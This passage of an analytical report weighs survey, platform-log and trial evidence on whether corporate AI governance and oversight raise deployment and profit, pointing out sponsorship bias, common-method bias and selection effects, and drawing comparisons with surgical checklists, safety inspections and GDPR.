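The best evidence on how much a sponsor's interest should lower confidence in a study comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed research comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often, and standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. This sponsorship bias appeared in a field with ethics committees, trial registers and hostile reviewers. A company commissioning a survey of executives has far more freedom, since it can choose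 the questions, the possible answers and which results to publish.

Protegrity's questionnaire shows how that freedom can affect results. EMA asked respondents to pick the main bottlenecks for their AI projects from seven options. Four of the options were about security reviews, compliance, or securing and approving access to data, which are roughly the areas Protegrity's products cover. Those four received 65% of all mentions, compared with the 57% expected if respondents had picked at random.

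Another question asked whether the organisation had deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns. The possible answers were "frequent", "occasionally", "rarely", and "no", which was defined as not yet having tried to deploy agents with access to the organisation's systems. A firm that had deployed such agents without any security restrictions had no accurate answer to choose. The word "diminished" is also loaded, because it covers an agent that can read only the data it needs, which Choi recommends for limiting the damage from a breach. Steffen writes that agents have limited autonomy "not by design, but by default", but nearly half of respondents said their agents operated within preapproved scopes, which seems to be a design choice.

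EMA then asked respondents how valuable they would find a solution that offered "AI-ready data without roadblocks" by protecting data inside the workflow. The question did not include a price, and 91.5% answered very or extremely valuable. Protegrity calls the research independent in its announcement, but the white paper's cover is marked "Prepared for" Protegrity.

Gartner does not make governance software, but its advice to readers of the 2025 survey includes deploying governance platforms and investing in governance products. It also ranks the companies that make them, and OneTrust advertises its place in the 2026 edition. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts that spending on AI governance will reach $492 million that year. Even so, Gartner reported a weaker association with value for third-party governance products than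 for regular assessments, which a firm can carry out without buying a platform. Organisations that bought the products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value.

### One person answers both questions

The EY and Gartner surveys asked each respondent both what oversight their organisation has and how well its AI is doing. Anything that sways a respondent's answers in general can therefore create a correlation between the two. Researchers call this common-method bias, and a survey with no sponsor could have the same problem.

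A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Half of the executives in a survey are cheerful about their company and half are gloomy. Of the cheerful ones, 80% say that it has real-time monitoring and 72% say that AI has raised revenue growth. Of the gloomy ones, 40% say the first and 36% say the second. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated, so monitoring has no effect on revenue whatsoever. Out of 100 executives, the counts are:

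| | Report monitoring | Of these, report growth | Report no monitoring | Of these, report growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cheerful | 40 | 28.8 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 50 gloomy | 20 | 7.2 | 30 | 10.8 |
| All | 60 | 36 (60%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |

In this example, 54% of respondents report growth overall, and those with monitoring are a third more likely to report it than those without. These figures almost exactly match EY's, yet mood produced all of the difference between the two groups. The same arithmetic works if "cheerful" means having a large AI budget, in which case the problem is an ordinary selection effect. The example shows that EY could have found what it did even if monitoring had no effect, given a plausible if rather large difference in mood, but it does not show that mood explains EY's result.

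Experimental evidence suggests that people infer their organisation's practices from its success. Staw (1975), in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, had small groups forecast a company's results from its financial data. He then told some groups, at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. People in the groups told they had done well described their group as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating. An executive who believes the AI programme is going well may likewise be more likely to describe a dashboard that someone checks weekly as "real-time monitoring".

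The usual remedy is to get the two measurements from different sources, as Podsakoff and colleagues recommended in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003). A surveyor could ask an engineer whether monitoring is running and ask the finance department how much AI has saved. This costs more than an online questionnaire, and the answers would be less favorable.

Executives may also not know the answers to the questions surveys ask. When EY asked its 975 respondents to match the right controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. About a quarter of chief information and technology officers did, compared with 6% of chief executives and 3% of chief marketing officers. Getting all five right is a strict standard, since someone with a 65% chance of getting each item right would meet it only 12% of the time. But the results suggest that many respondents don't clearly understand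 the controls, and EY relied on the same people to report which ones their company had.

They may not know the benefits any better. In a KPMG survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders in February 2026, which EconoTimes summarises, only 28% tracked operational or revenue outcomes linked to trusted AI. If EY's respondents are similar, most of them gave their impression of the benefits without having tracked them.

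EY has also published no adjustment for company size, industry or AI budget. Industry matters, at least. In technology, media and telecommunications, 74% of organisations had an oversight committee, compared with 61% elsewhere, and one would expect technology companies to earn more from AI with or without a committee. Country matters too. Frontier Enterprise's *Push for responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* reports that only 37% of respondents in Singapore saw revenue gains from AI, compared with 54% globally. That 17-point gap is about as large as the one between monitored and unmonitored firms, and nobody is claiming that it reflects monitoring. (In productivity, Singapore was ahead by 11 points.)

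Despite all this, EY writes of responsible AI as a "performance lever" and adds that "the latest data proves it".

### When the outcome is part of the cause

Gartner's survey also has a finding that is nearly circular. One of the five "governance practices" it recommends is expanding generative AI rollouts safely, beyond low-risk and trusted users. Organisations that can do this are 3.3 times more likely to report higher value, the largest exact multiple in the announcement. But wider use is most of what people mean by getting value from AI. A firm that gives a writing assistant to 5,000 employees will get more out of it than a firm that gives it to 50, even if neither has any governance. Gartner could defend calling this a governance practice by arguing that only well-governed firms can expand safely, but then it would need to show that the firms that expanded did so safely.

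The headline practice is a milder case. Regular performance assessments help managers find and drop systems that don't work, which could easily raise value. But they also give managers evidence of success to report, so a rival that gets the same value without measuring it will look worse in a survey. In a later article, Gartner reported that among 360 organisations surveyed in the same quarter, those with governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to have highly effective AI governance. This finding is even more circular, because the outcome is the quality of governance rather than anything governance is supposed to achieve.

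Grant Thornton's survey compares firms by how far they have got with AI, not by how they govern it. Of organisations with fully integrated AI, 58% report revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still piloting. This gap is unsurprising, since firms still piloting AI have had less chance to earn revenue from it. The link to governance comes from another question, in which 74% of the first group and 7% of the second were very confident that they could pass an independent governance audit within 90 days. Grant Thornton concludes from these answers that fully integrated organisations are "10 times more likely to pass" such an audit, although no audit took place.

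It also states that the successful organisations "built governance first". A survey of each firm at a single point in time cannot establish whether governance or success came first, and it is just as plausible that success led to governance.

EY's figures on losses are slightly stronger evidence. Organisations that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks reported having an average of 4.5 out of 10 appropriate controls, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Reverse causation does not explain this difference, because if large losses prompted firms to adopt controls, the firms with larger losses would be expected to have more of them. But optimistic respondents could have produced the same pattern by understating their losses and overstating their controls.

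These losses are also small relative to the companies' revenue. EY estimates an average loss of $4.4 million among companies that had any, which is 0.44% of revenue for the smallest companies in the sample, with revenue of $1 billion, and less for larger ones. Preventing such losses could well pay for a modest oversight team, but it could not account for the growth and savings that EY attributes to responsible AI. Those would have to come from somewhere else, such as wider deployment.

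### What the surveys do establish

Reviews delay AI projects at many large firms, often by months. Surveys from sponsors with different products, samples and questions all found this, and it is consistent with what people admit to doing. Executives have little reason to say falsely that their company broke its own rules, so the 47% figure for those who reported a bypass is more likely to be too low than too high.

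The delays have not stopped firms from expanding their use of AI. In Protegrity's survey, only 1.3% had paused AI initiatives over risk or compliance, and 88% planned to raise their budgets for agents by at least 10% within a year. Lower audit and compliance costs were the main benefit that 47% of respondents wanted from better data security and governance, while 24% chose faster revenue from new AI products. These managers seem to mind the cost of oversight at least as much as the delays.

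The surveys are also fairly good evidence against one version of the advocates' case, that simply having oversight measures gives a company an advantage. EY's respondents had on average implemented seven of the ten measures, and for every measure fewer than 2% had no plans to do so. With adoption this common, a company can gain an advantage over rivals only by doing oversight unusually well, which a yes-or-no question about whether a committee exists does not measure.

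The association with profit that EY reports is real, but it could have several causes, and the published figures don't help distinguish between them. The favourable surveys include no measurements of speed. The unfavourable ones record how long projects waited for a review, but not how long the same projects would have taken without one.

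## Platform usage records and the problem of selection

A software platform's logs record which tools each customer used and which systems went live, so the platform can measure how much AI its customers deploy without asking them. The most striking figures of this kind come from Databricks, which sells software for storing data and building AI systems. Its *State of AI Agents*, published in January 2026, reports that customers that use AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production. Customers that use evaluation tools, which test whether a system's answers are good enough, reportedly put nearly six times more into production.

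### What Databricks logged, and what it left out

The data cover more than 20,000 organisations, from startups to over 60% of the Fortune 500, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. They improve on the EY and Gartner surveys, in which one person described both the oversight and the results, because usage logs don't depend on anyone's optimism or memory. Customers using these tools therefore probably did run far more projects than other customers. But Databricks published almost nothing that would help to show whether the tools were the reason.

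"AI governance" seems to mean the use of Databricks' own product, AI Gateway, which sets guardrails and limits how many requests a system will accept. A bank with a strict approval committee and another vendor's monitoring software would count as having no governance. A company that runs most of its AI on a rival platform would appear in the logs with few projects and no gateway, which widens the gap between firms with and without governance for reasons unrelated to oversight. The measure is also somewhat circular, because request limits matter mainly for systems that people are already using, so a firm with nothing in production has little reason to switch them on.

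Databricks also reports the number of projects launched, not the success rate, so a firm that starts 120 projects and launches 12 will look better than one that starts two and launches one.

Databricks doesn't specify which firms it compares governance users with, and press accounts differ. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) compares them with "the average firm", while SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026* compares them with firms that don't use governance. If governance users run 12 times as many projects as the average customer, they can make up at most a twelfth of all customers, because otherwise their projects would exceed the total. If they make up 5% of customers, they run 60% of the projects, or about 28 times as many per firm as non-users.

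The order of events is also missing, but a comment from Craig Wiley, a senior director of product at Databricks, which sells governance tools, strongly suggests reverse causation. He told SiliconANGLE that governance is a "trailing behavior" and that companies start to worry about it once they have built enough "that it starts to get nerve-wracking". Yet Databricks also calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale, and says that governance and evaluation tools "have proven to be key drivers" of getting AI into production. Both accounts could be partly right if, for example, a firm adopts governance at ten projects and could not have reached thirty without it.

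Wiley also said that companies underuse evaluations because they are hard to do. Firms that do them anyway probably have better engineers, who would launch more projects with or without the tools.

### A twelvefold gap from a tool that does nothing

Differences in firm size alone could produce Databricks' figure. Imagine a platform with 1,000 customers and a governance tool that has no effect. The 200 large customers run 24 AI projects each, and 90% of these customers use the tool. The 800 small customers run one project each, and 5% of them use it.

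| | Firms using the tool | Their projects | Firms not using it | Their projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 180 | 4,320 | 20 | 480 |
| Small firms | 40 | 40 | 760 | 760 |
| All firms | 220 | 4,360 | 780 | 1,240 |
| Projects per firm | | 19.8 | | 1.6 |

Users of the tool run 12.5 times as many projects as non-users. But large firms run 24 projects and small firms run one, whether or not they use the tool, so the gap comes from firm size.

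A ratio of 12 requires strong assumptions. If the large firms ran ten projects each, the ratio would be 6.8. If only 60% of them used the tool, it would be 5.7. But customers range from startups to the world's largest companies, so the number of projects they run could easily differ by more than 24 to one, and size is only one of the factors that could affect both tool use and project counts.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on size, from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 54% were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of smaller ones. For AI agents, the figures were 40% and 22%. These are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many projects each firm runs, but the difference is in the direction the example requires.

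The same problem affects another popular comparison. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) finds that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI are far more likely to credit AI with over 5% of their operating profit, and concludes that such investment "is not a tax on innovation". An organisation that can spend $25 million on responsible AI is large and probably spends much more on AI itself.

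The twelvefold figure is compatible with a governance tool that is useful, useless or even mildly harmful. Suppose the tool in the example raised every user's output by 20%, which would be a very good result for software. The ratio would rise from 12.5 to 15, but nobody could tell from the 15 alone that a sixth of the users' output was due to the tool.

Comparing only firms of similar size would solve the problem in the example, because size is the only thing that differs. Real firms also differ in skill, budget and ambition, and it is hard to know whether a researcher has adjusted for enough of these differences.

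### One workforce, two estimates

In the Illinois wellness trial, selection made the programme appear to reduce spending on medical care. For many other outcomes, Jones and colleagues also made both an observational comparison of participants with non-participants and a randomised comparison.

Only 56% of the employees offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire, so the randomised comparison needed an extra step. Employees offered the programme spent an average of $10.80 a month more on medical care than those excluded. An offer that someone ignores presumably changes nothing, so the researchers attributed the whole difference to those who took part, which works out at about $18 a month per participant. This technique, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of participation that chance determined, so the kind of person who chooses to join doesn't bias the estimate.

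They then repeated both comparisons with statistical controls that an algorithm picked from a long list of pre-programme facts about each employee.

| First-year outcome | Participants minus non-participants | The same, with controls | Randomised estimate, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$52 |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
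| Entered the local running event | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points |
| Believes management prioritises health and safety | −0.4 points | −0.7 points | +7.7 points |

In the first four rows, the randomised estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A vendor with only the observational columns could have claimed that the programme cuts medical bills, increases gym visits and keeps people from quitting. The controls removed only about a quarter of the apparent saving on medical care.

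The last row shows that selection can also hide a real benefit. The programme improved employees' opinion of management in the first year, although the effect had faded by the second, and the observational comparison did not detect this improvement. Perhaps employees took the offer itself as a sign that management cared, whether or not they accepted it. If so, comparing people who had all received the offer could not reveal the effect.

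The trial's spending estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from a saving of about $64 a month to an extra cost of about $169, so a modest saving remains possible. The trial does exclude, just barely at the 99% level, a saving as large as the $104 in the observational estimate. The trial covered only one programme at one university, and the researchers had not planned the observational comparison in advance. After 30 months, they still found no significant effect on spending.

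To adjust for as much as Jones and colleagues did, Databricks would need to know each customer's AI budget, the skill of its engineers and how many projects it was planning before adopting the gateway. A platform's logs probably contain only rough indications of these.

### Checklists in eight hospitals, then in 101

Surgical checklists resemble AI oversight more closely than gym classes do, because a team has to finish the checks before it may proceed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports an early test of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955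 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Thousands of hospitals adopted the surgical safety checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, which pushed unenthusiastic hospitals to adopt it too. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

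| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Hospitals with a local lead and management support | Nearly every hospital in the province that performs surgery |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Ontario's rates were lower partly because its operations were easier. Day surgery made up 61% of its procedures, compared with about 10% in the pilot, so the relative change is the fairer comparison. The Ontario result is statistically compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range is hard to reconcile with checklists halving the number of deaths, though it does not show that they achieve nothing.

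Like the pilot, the Ontario study compared results before and after the checklist was introduced and had no control group. Its advantage is that it included reluctant hospitals as well as keen ones. Each pilot hospital needed a researcher to lead the project, supportive managers and a full-time data collector. Staff in the pilot also knew they were being studied, and people sometimes work better when they are watched, which is called the Hawthorne effect. At one pilot hospital, staff were already carrying out all six of the tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That share did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork may explain the fall, since the checklist also required briefings that nobody could measure. Extra attention may also have helped, although Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not account for the improvement.

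Defenders of checklists reasonably reply that Ontario's hospitals may not really have used them. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The objection is summed up in the headline of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which covers an editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote about the study. Ontario also required no team training. If staff were ticking boxes without doing the checks, the study measured the effect of requiring a checklist, and the effect of using one could be larger. A company's head office should probably care about both effects, given how many firms in the EY poll had bypassed their own AI governance process.

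However, measuring actual use reintroduces the selection problem. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a completed checklist had 77% lower odds of dying, and those with no checklist had 57% higher odds. The earlier patients had no checklist either, so its absence is unlikely to explain the higher odds. Staff probably skipped it in emergencies, when patients were more likely to die anyway. A platform that compares well-documented AI projects with undocumented ones would have the same problem.

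The best evidence on the other side comes from Scotland, which introduced checklists as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues of over five million admissions, which found a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. That comparison group makes the study's design stronger than that of the pilot or the Ontario study, though it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, an earlier review of 25 studies, found mixed results. A reasonable reading is that checklists probably save some lives where staff are trained and willing, and do much less where a ministry simply requires them.

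The Ontario data also show how success stories arise. Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. With that many hospitals, about five would show a significant change by chance alone. Any of the six could have published an honest case study crediting the checklist with the improvement, while the other three would probably have published nothing. Vendors choose their customer stories from much larger pools.

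### Profits have not followed so far

If governance had a large effect on profit, its rapid spread should eventually show up in the overall figures. Use of AI Gateway grew sevenfold in the nine months to October 2025. In McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations, the average score for responsible AI rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026 on a four-level scale. Over roughly the same period, Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents who said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%.

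This is a weak test. The two McKinsey surveys had different samples, and the 37% is the share of firms with any profit from AI, so it would stay flat even if those firms' profits doubled. Any benefit from governance may take years to appear. Other things changed too, including the cost of running AI, which about a fifth of respondents said had limited their use of it. The share might have fallen without better governance.

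The test is also too weak to detect a moderate benefit. Suppose the proportion of firms with good governance rose by ten percentage points in a year, and good governance makes a firm 15 points more likely to profit from AI, which is about equal to the revenue gap in EY's survey. The share of all firms that profit from AI would then rise by 1.5 points. Sampling error between two surveys of this size could hide a change twice as large.

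The share of AI-using organisations scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, while the share reporting a profit from AI did not change. Even if governance does get more projects into production, wider deployment has not yet led more firms to report a profit. This makes it hard to treat Databricks' project counts as evidence about earnings.

### A trial that a platform could run

Databricks could produce much stronger evidence from data it already has. If the number of active gateway customers grew sevenfold between January and October 2025, at least six in seven of October's customers were not using it in January. The logs should therefore contain months of activity from before most of them adopted it. An analyst could compare the change in each adopter's launch rate with the change over the same period at a similar firm that had not yet adopted the gateway. This comparison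 would probably reach level 3 on the Maryland scale. It would not fully address Wiley's point, because a firm that adopts governance just as its projects are multiplying will show a surge in launches afterward whether or not the tool contributes. Launches that were already speeding up before adoption would be a warning sign of this.

The platform could remove the selection problem by staggering access to new governance features. Every three months, it could open a new feature to another randomly chosen quarter of customers and compare the firms that have it with those still waiting. Every customer would eventually get the feature, and a gradual release is often prudent anyway. But the comparison ends once everyone has the feature, so slow benefits would be hard to detect.

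For a tool that is already on sale, the Illinois design would work better. Suppose 16,000 customers do not use the gateway. The platform picks half of them at random and offers them a free year of it and help with setup. By the end of the year, 40% of the firms with the offer use the gateway, and so do 10% of the others. Firms with the offer have launched an average of 3.3 projects, and the others 3.0. The difference of 0.3 comes from the additional 30% of firms that adopted the gateway because of the offer, so it added about one project for each of them.

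Some details would need care:

- The platform should randomise whole companies, because colleagues share tools and habits. Haynes and colleagues did not randomise operating rooms within a hospital for this reason, and the researchers in the second wellness trial randomised entire worksites.
- Both groups should get the same amount of help from the platform's engineers. Otherwise the trial might measure the value of free engineers.
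- It would need thousands of firms, because project counts vary so much. If their standard deviation were 8, the margin of error on that difference of 0.3 would be about 0.25, even with 8,000 firms in each group. Adjusting for how many projects each firm ran the year before would narrow it.
- The logs should record when each project had its first test, when it launched and whether the firm later withdrew it. The trial could then test whether governance gets a given project to users sooner.

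Databricks has little commercial reason to run this trial, since almost any honest result would be smaller than 12. Its customers have more reason to want it. Firms without the gateway would carry on with their committees, spreadsheets and rival products, so the trial would measure what the gateway adds beyond those alternatives, which buyers need to know before paying for it.

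## Randomised trials and changes in law

Researchers have run randomised trials, or close equivalents, on older forms of oversight, such as factory quality control and government safety inspections. None tested an AI governance programme inside a company, so their relevance depends on how closely the older measures resemble such a programme. The evidence on costs comes mainly from an experiment in which managers read about AI regulation and from a European law that changed the market for phone apps.

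### Quality control in Indian textile mills

In 2008 the economist Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues worked with 17 large textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants between them. The plants were disorganised, and cloth often came out with oil stains, broken threads or the wrong colour. Checking and mending the cloth took up 19% of the workforce.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes how consultants in the trial spent about 15 days on each plant, measuring things like output, defects and stock, and gave its managers a list of recommended changes. They then stayed another four months at 11 randomly chosen firms and helped introduce 38 practices, such as recording each quality problem by type and reviewing the records daily. The other six firms got only the initial diagnosis.

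The plants that got the help cut defects by roughly half (43% in the published paper) and raised output by 9.4%. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each plant's profit rose by about $325,000 a year, around 7% of sales for an average plant in the sample. The diagnosis and the four months of help took about 75 consultant-days per plant. A firm paying for them itself would therefore have recovered the fee within a year if the consultants charged less than about $4,300 a day.

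That is a very good return, but the profit figure is estimated from the operational changes, and 17 firms is a small sample. The 38 practices also included tidier factory floors and performance pay, so how much of the gain came from quality control is unknown.

The trial matters here mostly because it answers an obvious objection, which is that if oversight were profitable, firms would already be doing it. These mills were in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by size, and they had left a lot of money on the table. Their managers had often never heard of the less common practices, and apparently doubted that the common ones would pay. (J-PAL calls the evidence on their reasons speculative.)

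Recording faults by type and reviewing them daily is close to logging an AI system's errors and working through them. Both groups of mills got the list of recommendations, so the trial also suggests that a list achieves much less than help in carrying it out. But the mills started from a very low base, while the large companies in EY's survey had already adopted seven of ten oversight measures on average and probably have less to gain. The 38 practices were also standard in American, European and Japanese factories, so adopting them there would give a firm no edge over its rivals.

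### Random safety inspections

A mill bears most of the cost of its own spoiled cloth, but much of the cost of a workplace injury falls on the worker, so a firm's own interest is a weaker guide to how much it should do to prevent injuries. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. These inspections resemble outside audits of an AI system by someone with legal powers.

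In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained why the team measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order employers to keep fuller ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real injuries fall. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA, the federal regulator, fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. Comparisons of AI incident counts before and after a firm installs monitoring will have the same problem.

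Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the comparison firms. The decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years. Inspected firms showed no sign of the damage that critics of inspections predict. By 2006, about 18 of them (4.4%) had failed, compared with about 23 of the others (5.6%).

It is harder to tell whether an inspection saves the employer more than it costs. A 26% cut in compensation costs saves $6,566 a year, or about $33,000 over five years, and part of that goes to insurers. Levine puts the total saving at $98,000 to $197,000 by adding two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of direct costs. That multiplier comes from an insurer's survey of executives' impressions, and it accounts for at least two thirds of the total. Nobody measured what firms spent to comply.

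The business results don't settle it either, because they are too imprecise:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The direct saving is about 0.3% of the average firm's payroll. Neither a gain of that size nor a compliance bill several times larger would show up in these figures. The result is decent evidence that inspections don't ruin firms, but it does not show that they make firms richer.

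The regulator picked firms at random, but the researchers could see only the firms it picked, not the full list it picked from, so they had to find comparison firms by matching. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate" for this reason.

A larger federal study did have the original lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the same three researchers followed 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces. Over about four years, serious injuries fell by an estimated 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection and 4% at those inspectors actually visited. Both results were nearly, but not quite, statistically significant (p = 0.07), and again there was no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. The 4% probably understates the effect, because inspectors later visited 24%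 of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery. The researchers' published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a 9% reduction over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection.

Each of these inspections cost OSHA about $3,400. That is roughly $1,400 of public money per serious injury avoided on the published estimate, or $4,250 on the more cautious one, not counting what employers spent. This looks like good value for society as a whole.

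Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This supports concentrating AI reviews on the riskiest projects, as NVIDIA's framework does, provided that a firm can identify those projects in advance.

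### Letting people adjust a model's answers

Some oversight may be worthwhile because it makes people willing to use a system at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, but were told truthfully that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

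Only 32% of people chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. That rose to 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students. People who could change the forecasts made more accurate ones and earned more, mainly because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much control people had:

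| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

This is the cleanest evidence that control increases adoption, but it is also a bit alarming. A two-percentile adjustment is tiny compared with an average error of 17.5, yet it increased use nearly as much as an adjustment five times larger. People wanted some control but hardly cared how much. A firm could therefore get most of the increase in use from a control that catches almost no errors, and if the system were dangerous, the extra use would cause more harm. In the experiment, the extra use did no harm because the model was better than the people.

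The experiments also differed greatly from a company's approval process. Participants adjusted the forecasts themselves while using them, much as an employee might edit an AI-drafted letter. An employee who has to wait two months for a committee to decide whether the drafting tool is allowed has less control than before, and these experiments give no evidence that the wait would make the tool more appealing.

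### Managers who read about regulation

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested how the prospect of AI rules affects adoption. They surveyed more than a thousand American managers and randomly gave some of them information about a proposed general law on algorithms, the approach of their own industry's regulator, existing law that applied to AI, or California's new privacy law. All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in.

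Reading about the general law reduced that number by about 16%. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a later summary by the same researchers, gives the average as about 3.4 processes, so the drop is roughly half a process per firm. Managers also moved about three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into developing strategy, mostly from training staff and buying AI products. They planned to hire more managers, but no more of any other staff. Adoption fell more among small firms, which have fewer resources for dealing with rules.

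The 16% reflects managers' awareness of the law and worry about it, as well as any cost of complying with regulation. Managers who read about existing law also planned to use less AI, even though the law they faced had not changed. Some may not have known that employment and negligence law covered their AI systems, and others may have known but not thought about it.

It is also not clear that the drop in adoption was harmful. Brookings reports that all four kinds of information made managers attach more importance to safety. Some of the uses they dropped may have been bad ideas. The published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), describes the outcome as an intention to adopt AI, and people do not always act on their intentions. The managers also answered before generative AI spread,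 when declining to use AI was easier than it is now.

How someone describes the risk also seems to matter a lot. In an experiment reported in *The Managerial Effects* (2020), people deciding whether to adopt AI read opinion pieces on algorithmic unfairness. A fatalistic piece discouraged adoption, while one that the researchers called "counterfactual" encouraged it.

### Phone apps after a privacy law

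The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-documented case here of what happens when a rule takes effect. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. Among other duties, app developers had to let customers see, correct and erase their personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half once it took effect.

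NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the entry of new apps fell by 47% and that the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%. If the law had deterred only junk, the number of successes would have barely changed. Most of the withdrawn apps may still have been ones that nobody would miss, such as a torch app whose developer had abandoned it years earlier and did not want to deal with a new law.

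A modest compliance cost can remove good products along with bad ones. Suppose an app costs $1,500 to build and has a 1% chance of earning $200,000, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is $2,000, so it is worth building. If compliance adds $1,000, the total cost exceeds the expected revenue, and the app is no longer worth building. On average, one in every hundred such apps that developers give up on would have been a hit, and nobody could have known beforehand which one.

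Janßen and colleagues also built an economic model of the app market and compared its long-run state with and without GDPR. In the model, the law reduces total app use by about a third and consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about the same proportion. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions and exclude the value of any privacy gained, although NBER reports that apps did become less intrusive. Because an app store serves many countries, it is hard to find unaffected apps for comparison, so attributing the changes to the law depends heavily on their timing.

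For a company deploying AI, the closest parallel is a rule that every pilot project must pass the same full review. Most pilots fail, and nobody knows which will succeed, so adding the same work to each one will reduce the number of successes as well as failures. A light check on small pilots, followed by a serious review before wide release, avoids much of this loss. This argument is weaker where a single pilot can do great harm.

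The law may have helped some firms, because established apps faced less competition with half as many newcomers. That would be a competitive advantage, but it would come from keeping rivals out rather than from better safeguards.

### Can a rule make firms richer?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental regulation can make firms more competitive by pushing them to find improvements they had overlooked. This is called the Porter hypothesis, and vendors often make similar claims about AI governance.

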